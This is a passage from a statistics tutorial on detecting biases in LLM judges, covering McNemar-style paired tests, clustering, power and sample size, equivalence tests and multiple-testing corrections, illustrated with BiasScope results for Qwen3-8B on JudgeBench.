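The exact test is cautious when there are few flips. With ten, only splits of 9 to 1 or 10 to 0 pass, so an edit without a systematic effect passes 2 percent of the time, not 5. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and favored the mid-p version over the exact one. It subtracts the probability of the observed split, C(m, k) ÷ 2^m, from the exact p-value. The large-sample version instead compares

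z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

with a standard normal distribution, and p is below 0.05 when z is beyond ±1.96.

| Harmful and helpful flips | Exact p | Mid-p | Large-sample p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 5 and 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.109 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| 12 and 5 | 0.143 | 0.096 | 0.090 |

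The first row shows why the large-sample version is unsuitable for a handful of flips. It counts four harmful flips as significant, although four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses the test to compare programs that label medical papers, switches to mid-p when there are fewer than 20 flips. In the example with 100 pairs, the 7-point gap is not significant under any of the three versions.

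An interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of gaps that fit the data. The large-sample 95 percent interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n.

For 12 harmful and 5 helpful flips in 100 pairs, it runs from −1 to 15 points.

### An unpaired test needs a larger gap

Testers who have only the two error rates can still compare them as if they came from different sets of pairs. That wastes information, because a pair that is hard before the edit is usually still hard after it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for two sets of scores on the same questions:

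variance of the gap = [Var(before) + Var(after) − 2 Cov(before, after)] ÷ n

The unpaired test leaves out the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of scores rise and fall together. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a reduction of one half, from 1/6 to 1/12.

For a judge with an error rate of 37 percent on 620 pairs, a gap must be about 5.4 points to be significant in the unpaired test. In the paired test, the threshold is 1.96 × √(flip share ÷ 620), which is about 3.0 points at a flip share of 15 percent and 4.3 points at 30 percent. The two thresholds are equal at a flip share of 47 percent, the share expected if the second verdict were independent of the first.

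The flip share is often unknown until someone counts it, but Wang's rule of thumb is that when two models answer the same questions, the paired variance is usually close to the variance of one model's scores. At an error rate of 37 percent, this rule would give a flip share of about 23 percent and a threshold of 3.8 points. The rule comes from comparisons of different models, so it is only a rough guide for one judge reading two versions of an answer.

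Testers who have made neutral rewrites should use the verdicts on those as the "before" verdicts. A harmful flip is then a pair that the judge gets right after the neutral rewrite and wrong after the bias edit, and the test applies to the corrected gap.

### Qwen3-8B's 14 accepted biases

Lai and colleagues published the error rate for each of Qwen3-8B's accepted biases, and the table compares each rate with the baseline from the same round. The last column is calculated from these rates and is not a result from BiasScope. It gives the flip share below which the gap would be significant on 620 pairs under the large-sample paired test. "Any" means the gap would be significant at every possible flip share.

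| Accepted bias | Round | Baseline (percent) | Edited (percent) | Gap (points) | Significant if flip share is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 1 | 36.7 | 46.8 | 10.1 | Any |
| Educational | 2 | 36.6 | 46.7 | 10.1 | Any |
| Accuracy | 1 | 36.7 | 46.4 | 9.7 | Any |
| Educational value | 1 | 36.7 | 45.7 | 9.0 | Any |
| Explanation | 1 | 36.7 | 45.1 | 8.4 | Any |
| Length | 1 | 36.7 | 43.5 | 6.8 | 75% |
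| Confirmation | 2 | 36.6 | 42.7 | 6.1 | 60% |
| Information | 1 | 36.7 | 42.3 | 5.6 | 51% |
| Actionable information | 2 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 5.2 | 44% |
| Numerical | 3 | 37.1 | 41.3 | 4.2 | 28% |
| Formatting | 2 | 36.6 | 40.5 | 3.9 | 25% |
| Action | 1 | 36.7 | 40.5 | 3.8 | 23% |
| Stereotype | 1 | 36.7 | 37.5 | 0.8 | Never (exact test) |
| Moral licensing | 1 | 36.7 | 37.1 | 0.4 | Never (exact test) |

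Eight of the 14 biases pass even the unpaired test. Nine pass the paired test at a flip share of 30 percent, with actionable information bias added, and twelve pass at 15 percent, with the numerical, formatting and action biases added. These counts are not corrected for multiple tests, and a correction would make them smaller.

The gaps for moral licensing and stereotype bias can't reach significance in the exact test at any flip share. A gap of 0.8 points is at most five additional errors, and even five harmful flips with no helpful ones give a p-value of 0.063. That split would be significant in the mid-p test, but the error rates by subject show that it didn't occur for stereotype bias. After the stereotype bias edit, Qwen3-8B made about seven fewer errors in general knowledge and mathematics combined and about twelve more in coding and reasoning. So there were at least roughly seven helpful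 flips and twelve harmful ones, which puts the exact p-value at 0.36 or higher.

The four biases with gaps between 3.8 and 5.2 points remain undecided because Lai and colleagues report no flip counts. If Wang's rule of thumb held here, the numerical and formatting biases would pass and action bias would be borderline. Anyone who has the saved verdicts could settle all four by counting the flips.

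### Several pairs from one question

The calculations so far assume that pairs are independent, which isn't fully true of JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of 14 college subjects, had both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them, and kept 11 pairs per subject for each model. One question can therefore supply two pairs, and a judge that misunderstands the question may flip on both. The overlap may be greater in reasoning, where a sample of 100 questions yielded 98 pairs from GPT-4o and 51 from Claude. If both models answered the same 100 questions and each question gave at most one pair per model, at least 49 questions supplied two pairs.

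Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. Score each pair 1 for a harmful flip, −1 for a helpful flip and 0 for no change, and subtract the gap from every score. Then

standard error = √(sum over questions of [total score for the question]²) ÷ n.

When the gap is small, two harmful flips add about 4 to the sum if they are on the same question and about 2 if they are on separate questions. A harmful and a helpful flip on the same question nearly cancel.

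In tests with Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

JudgeBench's clusters are much smaller. In the worst case, all 270 Claude pairs would share a question with a GPT-4o pair, and the two verdicts on each shared question would always change together. This would make the standard error 37 percent larger and raise the threshold at a flip share of 30 percent from 4.3 to 5.9 points. Seven of Qwen3-8B's 14 biases would still pass.

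The correction matters more for JudgeBench-Pro, because its 1,178 pairs are edited versions of at most 620 originals. It also matters more for a test that pools several edits of the same answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* applies McNemar's test to flips pooled over all its bias types, so if an item appears under several types, its flips are not independent. Pooling also means that one strong bias can make the result for the whole set significant.

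The bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. It repeatedly samples from the data with replacement and recalculates the gap each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) samples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, to preserve the dependence between paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical LLM evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

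### Missing verdicts change the denominator

A program can't always extract a verdict from a judge's answer. BiasScope's published rates suggest that this happened a few times with Qwen3-8B. No whole number of errors in 620 pairs gives a rate that rounds to the first baseline, 36.7 percent, but 227 errors in 618 pairs does. The other rates in the table also fit totals between 617 and 620.

This reconstruction works only if mathematics has 112 pairs and general knowledge has 286, rather than 90 and 308. Lai and colleagues probably count the 22 mathematics pairs from the college exam questions as mathematics rather than general knowledge. The guessing band for mathematics would then run from 40.7 to 59.3 percent, and all seven judges would fall below it, not six.

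Two missing verdicts can matter when the gap is tiny. For moral licensing, the reconstructed counts are 230 errors in 620 edited pairs and 227 in 618 original ones. If the judge had erred on both missing pairs, the difference would shrink from three errors to one.

When either verdict in a pair is missing, the simplest remedy is to drop that pair from both runs and report how many verdicts each run is missing. This can distort the result if the edit itself causes verdicts to go missing, for example by making answers so long that the judge has too little room to finish. Testers can check by recalculating the gap twice, once counting every missing verdict in favor of the bias and once counting every one against it. The check matters most for judges that often fail to give a verdict, such as Prometheus2-bgb-8x7b, a fine-tuned judge that gave no valid verdict in 246 of 700 attempts in Tan and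 colleagues' evaluation.

Ryu and colleagues counted their 35 unreadable verdicts (less than 0.04 percent) as neutral, which could not inflate the shift towards biased verdicts they reported.

### Small validation sets

The large-sample formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. To test this on small benchmarks, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with known accuracy on 3 to 100 questions. They then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval for a single model contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. In paired comparisons on small sets, the usual intervals and the bootstrap both fell well short of their stated coverage. Clustered standard errors didn't solve the problem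 for clustered questions either.

The problem is clearest when no verdicts flip. If a judge gives the same verdict before and after the edit on all 30 pairs, the large-sample interval for the gap runs from zero to zero, as if the testers had proved that the edit has no effect.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for small sets. These start with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. For a flip table, testers can start with a uniform Dirichlet(1, 1, 1, 1) prior over the probabilities of the four cells and add the observed counts to its four parameters. Bowyer and colleagues use the same model for other two-by-two tables. With no flips in 30 pairs, it gives a 95 percent interval for the gap from −8.7 to 8.7 points, which is much more reasonable for so few pairs.

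With so few pairs, the prior visibly affects the result. Under this prior, the expected flip rate is half of all verdicts, which is too high for most edits, so testers should check whether a different prior changes the conclusion.

Under the same model, the probability that harmful flips are more likely than helpful ones is 99.4 percent for a split of 9 against 1 and 96.7 percent for 8 against 2. With the uniform prior, when harmful flips are in the majority, this probability always equals one minus half the mid-p value, so the two approaches agree closely on direction.

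### A regression model for more complicated designs

McNemar's test compares one judge's verdicts under two conditions. Testers who have several judges, several edits and both answer orders may prefer a single statistical model for all the data. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for this, which uses Bayesian regression to estimate how a verdict depends on the judge and on features of the answers.

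Their example for length bias has a person and an LLM judge compare answers from three models. For each comparison, p is the probability that the grader picks the answer from the first-listed model, and

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁(pair of models) + β₂(grader) + β₃(grader) × length difference,

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). Each grader has its own β₃, and a positive value means that it tends to pick longer answers. The model assumes that the graders' values come from a common distribution, so a grader with few verdicts borrows information from the others. To check whether length matters at all, Dubois and colleagues compare how well the model predicts unseen data with and without the length term.

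All their data are simulated, so the example shows how to use the method and not how biased real judges are. The model also has no measure of each answer's quality. If longer answers are often better, a fair judge will have a positive β₃ too. An edit to answers with known labels avoids this problem, and a version for a BiasScope test could be

logit(probability of an error) = α(pair) + β × edited + γ × rejected answer first.

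"Edited" is 1 after the edit and 0 before it, so β measures the effect of the edit. Each pair has its own α, which accounts for the pairing, and a further term for the question would account for clustering. Such a model can agree with the simpler tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a related model gives the same paired and clustered estimates as Miller's formulas for two language models, and extends it to more than two.

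The framework can also be used to show that an effect is negligible. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a range of effects too small to matter and checking whether the whole interval lies inside it. They mention a common choice of −0.18 to 0.18 on the logit scale. For a judge with an error rate of 37 percent, a shift of 0.18 raises the rate by about 4 percentage points, so this range is suitable only if testers consider a rise of that size negligible.

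### How to read the p-value

A p-value of 0.02 means that an edit with no systematic effect would produce a split at least this uneven 2 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 2 percent chance that the judge is unbiased. To estimate the probability of a bias, testers would also need to know how plausible the bias was before the test.

A small p-value does not mean the effect is large. Six harmful flips and no helpful ones in 620 pairs are significant, but the gap is only 1 percentage point. Lukassen and colleagues had this problem with judges that nearly always repeat their verdicts, because even a handful of changes is then significant. If they had relied on significance alone, they would have labelled almost every one of their tests a bias, so they also required a minimum effect.

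The test can't identify the cause of a gap either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* found significantly more harmful than helpful flips for almost all its judges, and attributes this to "systematic bias rather than random noise". But confusion can produce the same result. If an edit made Qwen3-8B replace half of its 620 verdicts with coin tosses, the expected counts would be about 98 harmful flips and 57 helpful ones, which give a p-value of about 0.001.

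A large p-value is not evidence that a bias is absent. If action bias had a flip share of 30 percent, its gap of 3.8 points would not be significant, but the 95 percent interval would run from −0.5 to 8.1 points. The data would be compatible with both no effect and an effect larger than the average gap in BiasScope.

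## Choose the threshold and the number of pairs

A statistically significant gap may be too small to matter, and a test with too few pairs may fail to detect a large gap. How strict the threshold should be depends on what the testers will do with the result.

### What each threshold lets through

BiasScope accepts a bias if the error rate rises at all. Testers could instead require a rise larger than rerun noise, a statistically significant rise, or a rise large enough to change a decision. The table compares these thresholds for 620 pairs, a flip share of 20 percent and a judge that changes 5 percent of its verdicts on a rerun. Under the strictest threshold, testers decide in advance that gaps of up to 3 points don't matter, and accept a bias only if the whole 95 percent interval lies above 3 points. The last column applies each threshold to the gaps of Qwen3-8B's 14 accepted biases, assuming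 the same flip share for each. These are calculations, not results from BiasScope.

| Threshold | Smallest gap that passes (points) | Edit with no systematic effect passes | True 5-point gap passes | Qwen3-8B biases that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rise | 0.2 | 48% | over 99% | 14 |
| Beyond rerun noise | 1.8 | 17% | 97% | 12 |
| Statistically significant | 3.5 | 3% | 80% | 12 |
| Large enough to matter | 6.6 | under 0.1% | 20% | 6 |

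Accepting any rise in the error rate makes sense for screening if a second test on new pairs will catch the false alarms. This rule lets through almost half of the edits that have no systematic effect, and it still misses a true gap of 2 points about one time in seven. BiasScope has no second test, so its screening rule also determines which biases enter the final library.

The rerun-noise threshold is stricter, but it leaves out data noise, so 17 percent of edits with no systematic effect still pass it. It suits a narrower question, such as whether a new version of a judge does worse on a fixed set of pairs a company always uses. A fixed tolerance, like the 0.02 Kim and colleagues used, is a cruder form of this threshold.

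Statistical significance is a reasonable minimum for reporting that a bias exists, but a small test exaggerates the gaps that reach it. In the example, a true gap of 2 points is significant only if it is measured as 3.5 points or more. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their authorization, highlights results that are significant but smaller than the effect its 45 paired scenarios could reliably detect, so the reported sizes of those effects may be exaggerated.

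The strictest threshold is for certifying that a bias is big enough to act on, for example by replacing the judge. It misses many biases that matter. A true gap of 5 points passes only 20 percent of the time, even though it is above the 3-point minimum, while a true gap of 10 points passes 98 percent of the time.

### Set the minimum gap from the use

Whether 3 points is the right minimum depends on the decision. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B and picks A's answer 53 percent of the time. In 60 percent of the comparisons only A's answer has the suspected feature, and in 10 percent only B's does. A preference for the feature helps A in the first group and B in the second, so half of the shift it causes ends up in A's overall win rate. The smallest shift that could explain A's lead is

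minimum shift = (A's win rate − 50) ÷ (share where only A has the feature − share where only B has it),

which here is 3 ÷ 0.5, or 6 points. If the feature is equally common in both systems' answers, a bias towards it favors neither on average and can't reorder them, however large it is.

The direction from a mirrored test is the best measure to compare with this minimum, because A's answer will sometimes be better and sometimes worse. A gap measured by editing only rejected answers covers just the cases where A's answer is worse. The calculation also assumes that the feature sways the judge as much in the real comparisons as in the validation set.

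For a team that uses the judge to label training data, the minimum depends on how many extra wrong labels the team can tolerate. If 20 percent of pairs have the feature only in the worse answer, and the team accepts one extra wrong label per 100, the minimum is 5 points.

A very small lead gives a very small minimum, but the lead may be noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of neighbors in the ranking, the benchmark had too few questions to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the displayed size. Looking for a bias that could reverse a lead makes little sense if another set of questions might also reverse it.

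### The sample-size formula

Once testers have a minimum gap g and an estimate of the flip share s, they can work out how many pairs they need. If the edit has no systematic effect, the measured gap has a standard deviation of √(s/n). If there is a true gap g, the standard deviation is √((s − g²)/n). For the test to succeed with the desired power, the true gap has to be z_b standard deviations above the significance cutoff, which is itself z_a standard deviations above zero:

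g = z_a√(s/n) + z_b√((s − g²)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [z_a√s + z_b√(s − g²)]² ÷ g²

For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, z_a is 1.96 and z_b is 0.84. Both s and g are proportions, so 5 percentage points is written as 0.05. The formula comes from a 1987 article by R. J. Connor in *Biometrics*, and online tools such as *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* use it in this form.

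| True gap (points) | Pairs at a flip share of 10% | Pairs at 20% | Pairs at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 | 155 | 234 |
| 5 | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 3 | 870 | 1,742 | 2,614 |
| 2 | 1,960 | 3,923 | 5,885 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, and doubling the flip share doubles that number. JudgeBench's 620 pairs are just about enough to detect a 5-point gap at a flip share of 20 percent.

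Kotawala tested a nearly identical formula on three real pairs of models. In 1,000 random samples of the size the formula gave, the paired test detected the difference about 80 percent of the time, as intended. Across 40 pairs of models, the paired design typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

The formula assumes the large-sample test. Fagerland and colleagues found that the mid-p version needs at most three more pairs, but that the exact version has considerably less power. With 155 pairs, a 10-point gap and a flip share of 20 percent, the exact test has roughly 75 percent power and needs about 20 more pairs to reach 80 percent.

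A test also needs more pairs when some of them share a question. In *Qistas*, a protocol for testing whether language models treat social groups equally, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) plan for two pairs per template with a correlation of 0.3. They therefore divide the number of pairs by 1.3 to get the effective number. With the same overlap, a test that needs 626 independent pairs would need 814.

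Power calculators for unpaired data can lead users to test too few pairs. Kotawala gives an example with accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3, which requires 1,028 questions. A user who takes the per-group result from an unpaired calculator and multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets 515. The free program G*Power produces this error if the user picks its test for two independent proportions, but it also has an option for the paired test, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains.

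### The smallest gap a given set can detect

The number of pairs is often fixed. Testers can then solve the same formula for g to find the smallest gap that the test detects with 80 percent power.

| Pairs | Flip share 10% | Flip share 20% | Flip share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | none | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| 150 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 12.4 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| 620 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

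With 73 pairs and a flip share of 10 percent, the formula shows that the test needs a gap of 10.2 points to reach 80 percent power. The gap can't exceed the flip share, so the test would fall short of that power even if every flip were harmful.

Because the flip share matters so much, one gap can be more trustworthy than another of the same size. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares ways of helping models answer questions about videos, therefore reports the flips in each direction and the smallest detectable effect for every comparison. One type of change flipped only 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the answers, so a 3.0-point gain from it was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from a change that flipped more answers.

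A test can detect some effects below the detectable size more often than it misses them, so the paper overstates the problem when it describes such effects as "more often missed than found". With 620 pairs and a flip share of 20 percent, the smallest detectable gap is 5.0 points, but the test detects a true 4-point gap about 60 percent of the time. It misses more often than it detects only when the true gap is below the significance cutoff of 3.5 points.

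### Estimate the flip share from a pilot

Testers can estimate the flip share by running the edit on a pilot batch of pairs and counting the verdicts that change. The pilot should use the same comparison as the final test, such as a bias edit against a neutral rewrite.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many pairs a test needs. If 20 of 100 verdicts flip in the pilot, the 95 percent confidence interval for the flip share runs from about 13 to 29 percent. The testers might then need between about 415 and 905 pairs to detect a 5-point gap.

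They can keep the pilot pairs in the final test if they set the sample size from the number of flips and ignore their direction. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) prove this for medical trials in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*. If the treatment has no effect, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, however many flips there are. Using the number of flips to choose the sample size therefore doesn't change the rate of false positives.

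Their simulations also show that estimating the flip share from a small first batch increases the final sample size. With a flip share of 20 percent and a true gap of 15 points, a study would need 72 pairs if the flip share were known in advance. When the first batch had 15 pairs, the final sample averaged 96 because the estimated flip share was so imprecise. With a first batch of 60, it averaged 79. The power stayed between 83 and 86 percent in all cases.

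Testers who check the gap after every batch and stop as soon as it is significant will get too many false positives, because each check is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. Sequential tests allow repeated checks, but in Kotawala's analysis they roughly doubled the threshold.

If a pilot is impossible, the two error rates, e₀ and e₁, still limit the flip share. The share must be at least as large as the gap between them. For the upper limit, *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses the value for independent results, e₀ + e₁ − 2e₀e₁. For a rise from 37 to 42 percent, the range is 5 to 48 percent. Planning for 48 percent would take about 1,500 pairs, which is safe but probably more than necessary. Earlier results can narrow the range. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used past results from the GLUE language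 benchmark to predict how often two models would disagree, based on one model's accuracy and the difference in accuracy between them.

### What researchers have shown with small sets

A small sample can be enough when the effect is very large. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23, and GPT-4 failed on 2.

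The published totals don't show which answers each judge failed on, but Claude-v1 must have failed on at least 19 that GPT-4 handled correctly. Even in the case least favorable to a difference, with 21 answers on which only Claude-v1 failed and 2 on which only GPT-4 did, the exact p-value is below 0.0001.

Another of their experiments was less conclusive. GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, giving 20 verdicts per prompt. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases with the standard prompt, in 6 when it had to reason step by step, and in 3 when it also had a reference answer. The p-value for each comparison depends on how many failures the two prompts have in common. For 6 against 3, it is at least 0.25, so the difference isn't significant. For 14 against 6, it is between 0.008 and 0.12, and for 14 against 3, it is at most 0.013. All of these p-values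 are too small, because they are calculated as if the 20 verdicts on ten questions were independent.

Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and that Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25 percent higher. They concluded that they had too little data to say whether judges favor their own answers.

Later tests are larger. Ye and colleagues list 150, 439 or 500 items in CALM, depending on the bias. In November 2026, Casu and colleagues reused this data to compare ordinary judges with diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing it word by word. They found only 150 items for emotional language in the released data, although the CALM paper lists 500.

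In their results, emotional rewrites changed about 28 percent of the verdicts, and 97 percent of those changes went against the rewritten answer. A sample of 150 pairs is enough to detect this net shift of roughly 26 points, since at that flip share it can detect shifts as small as 12 points. Many of BiasScope's gaps are much smaller. At the same flip share, 150 pairs would usually miss a gap of 6.9 points, the average for BiasScope's accepted biases.

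### Gaps within one subject are imprecise

A set of pairs that is large enough overall may be far too small when testers divide it by subject. Tan and colleagues built only 73 coding pairs, so a single verdict changes the coding error rate by 1.4 points. At a flip share of 20 percent, the 95 percent interval around a coding gap is about 10 points either way.

This matters for Lai and colleagues' results for each subject. For Qwen3-8B, the numerical bias edit raised the error rate by 5.3 points on general knowledge and lowered it by 2.7 points on coding. Chance could easily explain this apparent reversal of the preference. The drop on coding is only two verdicts, and at a flip share of 20 percent, the 8-point difference between the two changes has a standard deviation of nearly 6 points.

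Testers who want to claim that a bias is stronger in one subject than in another should test the difference between the two gaps. It isn't enough for one gap to be significant and the other not. Detecting a 5-point gap separately in each of four subjects would take about 2,500 pairs at that flip share. Alseelawi and Aljumaily avoid the problem by deciding in advance that only results for a whole type of test can confirm a hypothesis, and that results for single domains are descriptive.

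### Show that a bias is too small to matter

A test with 100 pairs and a flip share of 20 percent misses a true 5-point gap about 80 percent of the time, so finding no bias is weak evidence that there is none. Alseelawi and Aljumaily require every report of "no evidence" to state the smallest effect the test could have detected. In their comparison of refusals, which has 50 pairs and an assumed flip share of 30 percent, the smallest detectable effect is a gap of about 20 points.

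An equivalence test provides positive evidence that a gap is small. Researchers choose a margin M, the largest gap they would consider negligible. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a true gap of M or more and one to reject a true gap of −M or less. Both tests reject at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −M and M.

Casu and colleagues used this method to compare how well diffusion judges and ordinary judges agree with people. On their scale, where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the difference was −0.003, with a 90 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.037. The whole interval is within their margin of ±0.05, so they call the two kinds of judge equivalent. That margin is fairly generous, because the best and worst of the six judges differed by only about 0.10.

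Testers using the same method could report that a bias accepted by BiasScope's rule is too small to matter. The rule accepted "moral licensing" for Qwen3-8B on a gap of 0.4 points. If testers consider 5 points negligible and use that as the margin, the gap would pass an equivalence test at any flip share up to 48 percent, which is more than two independent sets of verdicts would produce. With a margin of 3 points, it would pass only if the flip share were below about 15 percent.

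Equivalence tests need slightly more pairs than tests to detect a gap of the same size. At a flip share of 20 percent and a true gap of zero, an equivalence test with 80 percent power needs about 690 pairs for a margin of 5 points and 4,280 for a margin of 2 points. With 100 pairs, the smallest margin testers could expect to meet is about 13 points.

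## Correct for testing many candidate biases

The calculations so far assume that only one candidate bias is tested, but BiasScope accepted up to 48 per judge and must have tested at least that many.

### What passes when the judge has no bias

Suppose a teacher model proposes 20 candidate biases, and the judge has none of them. On 620 pairs with a flip share of 20 percent, each edit still has a 48 percent chance of raising the error rate, so BiasScope's rule would accept nine or ten false biases on average. An uncorrected significance test would accept about one false bias for every two runs of 20 candidates.

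False biases in the library also influence which candidates the teacher proposes in later rounds, because the teacher draws on the library when it edits answers to provoke new errors.

The gaps that pass will look too large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set, which is the same kind of rule. If a candidate has a true effect δ and the measurement has a standard error e, the accepted measurements exceed the true effect on average by

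overstatement = e × φ(δ/e) ÷ Φ(δ/e),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. Hu and Tang work out the case of a harmful rewrite with a true effect of −e, for which the overstatement is 1.53e. For an edit with no effect, it is 0.8e. With 620 pairs and a flip share of 20 percent, e is 1.8 points, so false biases would pass with an average gap of 1.4 points. BiasScope's averages of 4.5 to 10.8 points are well above that, so its accepted biases can't all be products of chance.

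The candidate biases are also all measured against the same baseline, the judge's error rate on the original answers. If the original wording happens to suit the judge, that error rate is too low and every gap measured against it is too large. In Hu and Tang's experiments, this shared error made up 40 to 56 percent of the noise variance.

A shared baseline makes the number of false biases much less predictable. If none of the 20 edits has an effect, the original set's error rate is equally likely to take any rank among the 21 sets. Ignoring ties, every number of false biases from 0 to 20 is then equally likely. The average is still about ten, but the chance of 15 or more is 29 percent, compared with 2 percent if each candidate had its own baseline. Using the average of several neutral rewrites as the baseline reduces the error that all the comparisons share.

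### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 candidates, each p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.0025. The chance of accepting even one false bias is then at most 5 percent, no matter how the tests are related.

The correction makes real biases harder to detect. On 620 pairs with a flip share of 20 percent, the gap needed for significance rises from 3.5 to 5.4 points, and the chance of detecting a true 5-point gap falls from 80 to 40 percent. Restoring 80 percent power takes about 1,190 pairs instead of 626. Each further candidate adds fewer pairs, and testing 100 would require about 1,490. Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons multiply the required sample by 2.11.

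Holm's method refines Bonferroni by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It never detects fewer effects than Bonferroni, but the gain is usually small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, in simulations with right-or-wrong data, Holm detected 21.9 percent of the true effects and Bonferroni 21.0 percent.

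Testers who can live with a few false biases can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false biases among those accepted. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends this for exploratory work. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Testers sort the M p-values from smallest to largest and, in the notation of *Incoherent Values?* (2026), compute an adjusted value for the one at rank i:

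q(i) = the smallest value of p(j) × M ÷ j among all ranks j ≥ i

Every candidate with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 is accepted as a bias. This limits the share of false biases only on average over many runs, so when candidates are compared with a shared baseline, the share in a single run can be much higher.

Both methods need the number of candidates tested (M), including those that failed. *evalci* (2026) notes that leaving out unreported comparisons is a common error. The table shows how many of Qwen3-8B's 14 accepted biases would pass for different values of M. The calculation assumes a flip share of 20 percent and no significant gaps among the candidates that failed.

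| Candidates tested | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

Length bias and the five biases with gaps above 8 points would remain significant after correction even if Lai and colleagues had tested 100 candidates. Whether the other biases remain significant depends on how many candidates failed.

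### Confirm the survivors on fresh pairs

A stricter threshold lets fewer false biases through, but the measured gaps that pass it are more inflated. The next table shows the average measured gap, in points, among candidates that pass each threshold on 620 pairs with a flip share of 20 percent.

| True gap | Any rise | Significant, uncorrected | Significant after Bonferroni for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
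| 0 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

To find out how large a bias is, testers should therefore measure it again on pairs that were not used to select it. Hu and Tang measured how much this can matter in a preregistered study. The final scores of their self-improving systems were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the exaggeration on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

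A second test also needs a milder correction, because it covers only the candidates that passed the first. If ten of 20 candidates pass, confirming a 5-point gap with 80 percent power takes about 1,060 new pairs. Splitting an existing set is a poor substitute for collecting new pairs. With 310 JudgeBench pairs for screening and another 310 for confirming ten candidates, a true 5-point gap would pass both tests only about 20 percent of the time, half as often as it would pass a single Bonferroni-corrected test on all 620.

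Testers can also run their whole procedure on data that contain no effect. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) did this for audits that check whether a model treats a combination of identities, such as gender and religion, differently from what each identity alone would predict. It used 150 datasets built without any such interactions. A common criterion flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups per dataset, while the paper's own method flagged 0.09. Multiple testing caused only some of these false positives, because the common criterion also flags subgroups where two ordinary effects simply add up.

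For BiasScope, the equivalent would be to submit 20 neutral rewrites as if they were candidate biases and count how many pass. If nearly all pass, the judge is responding to rewriting in general, and no multiple-testing correction will remove that effect.

### A stricter automated search

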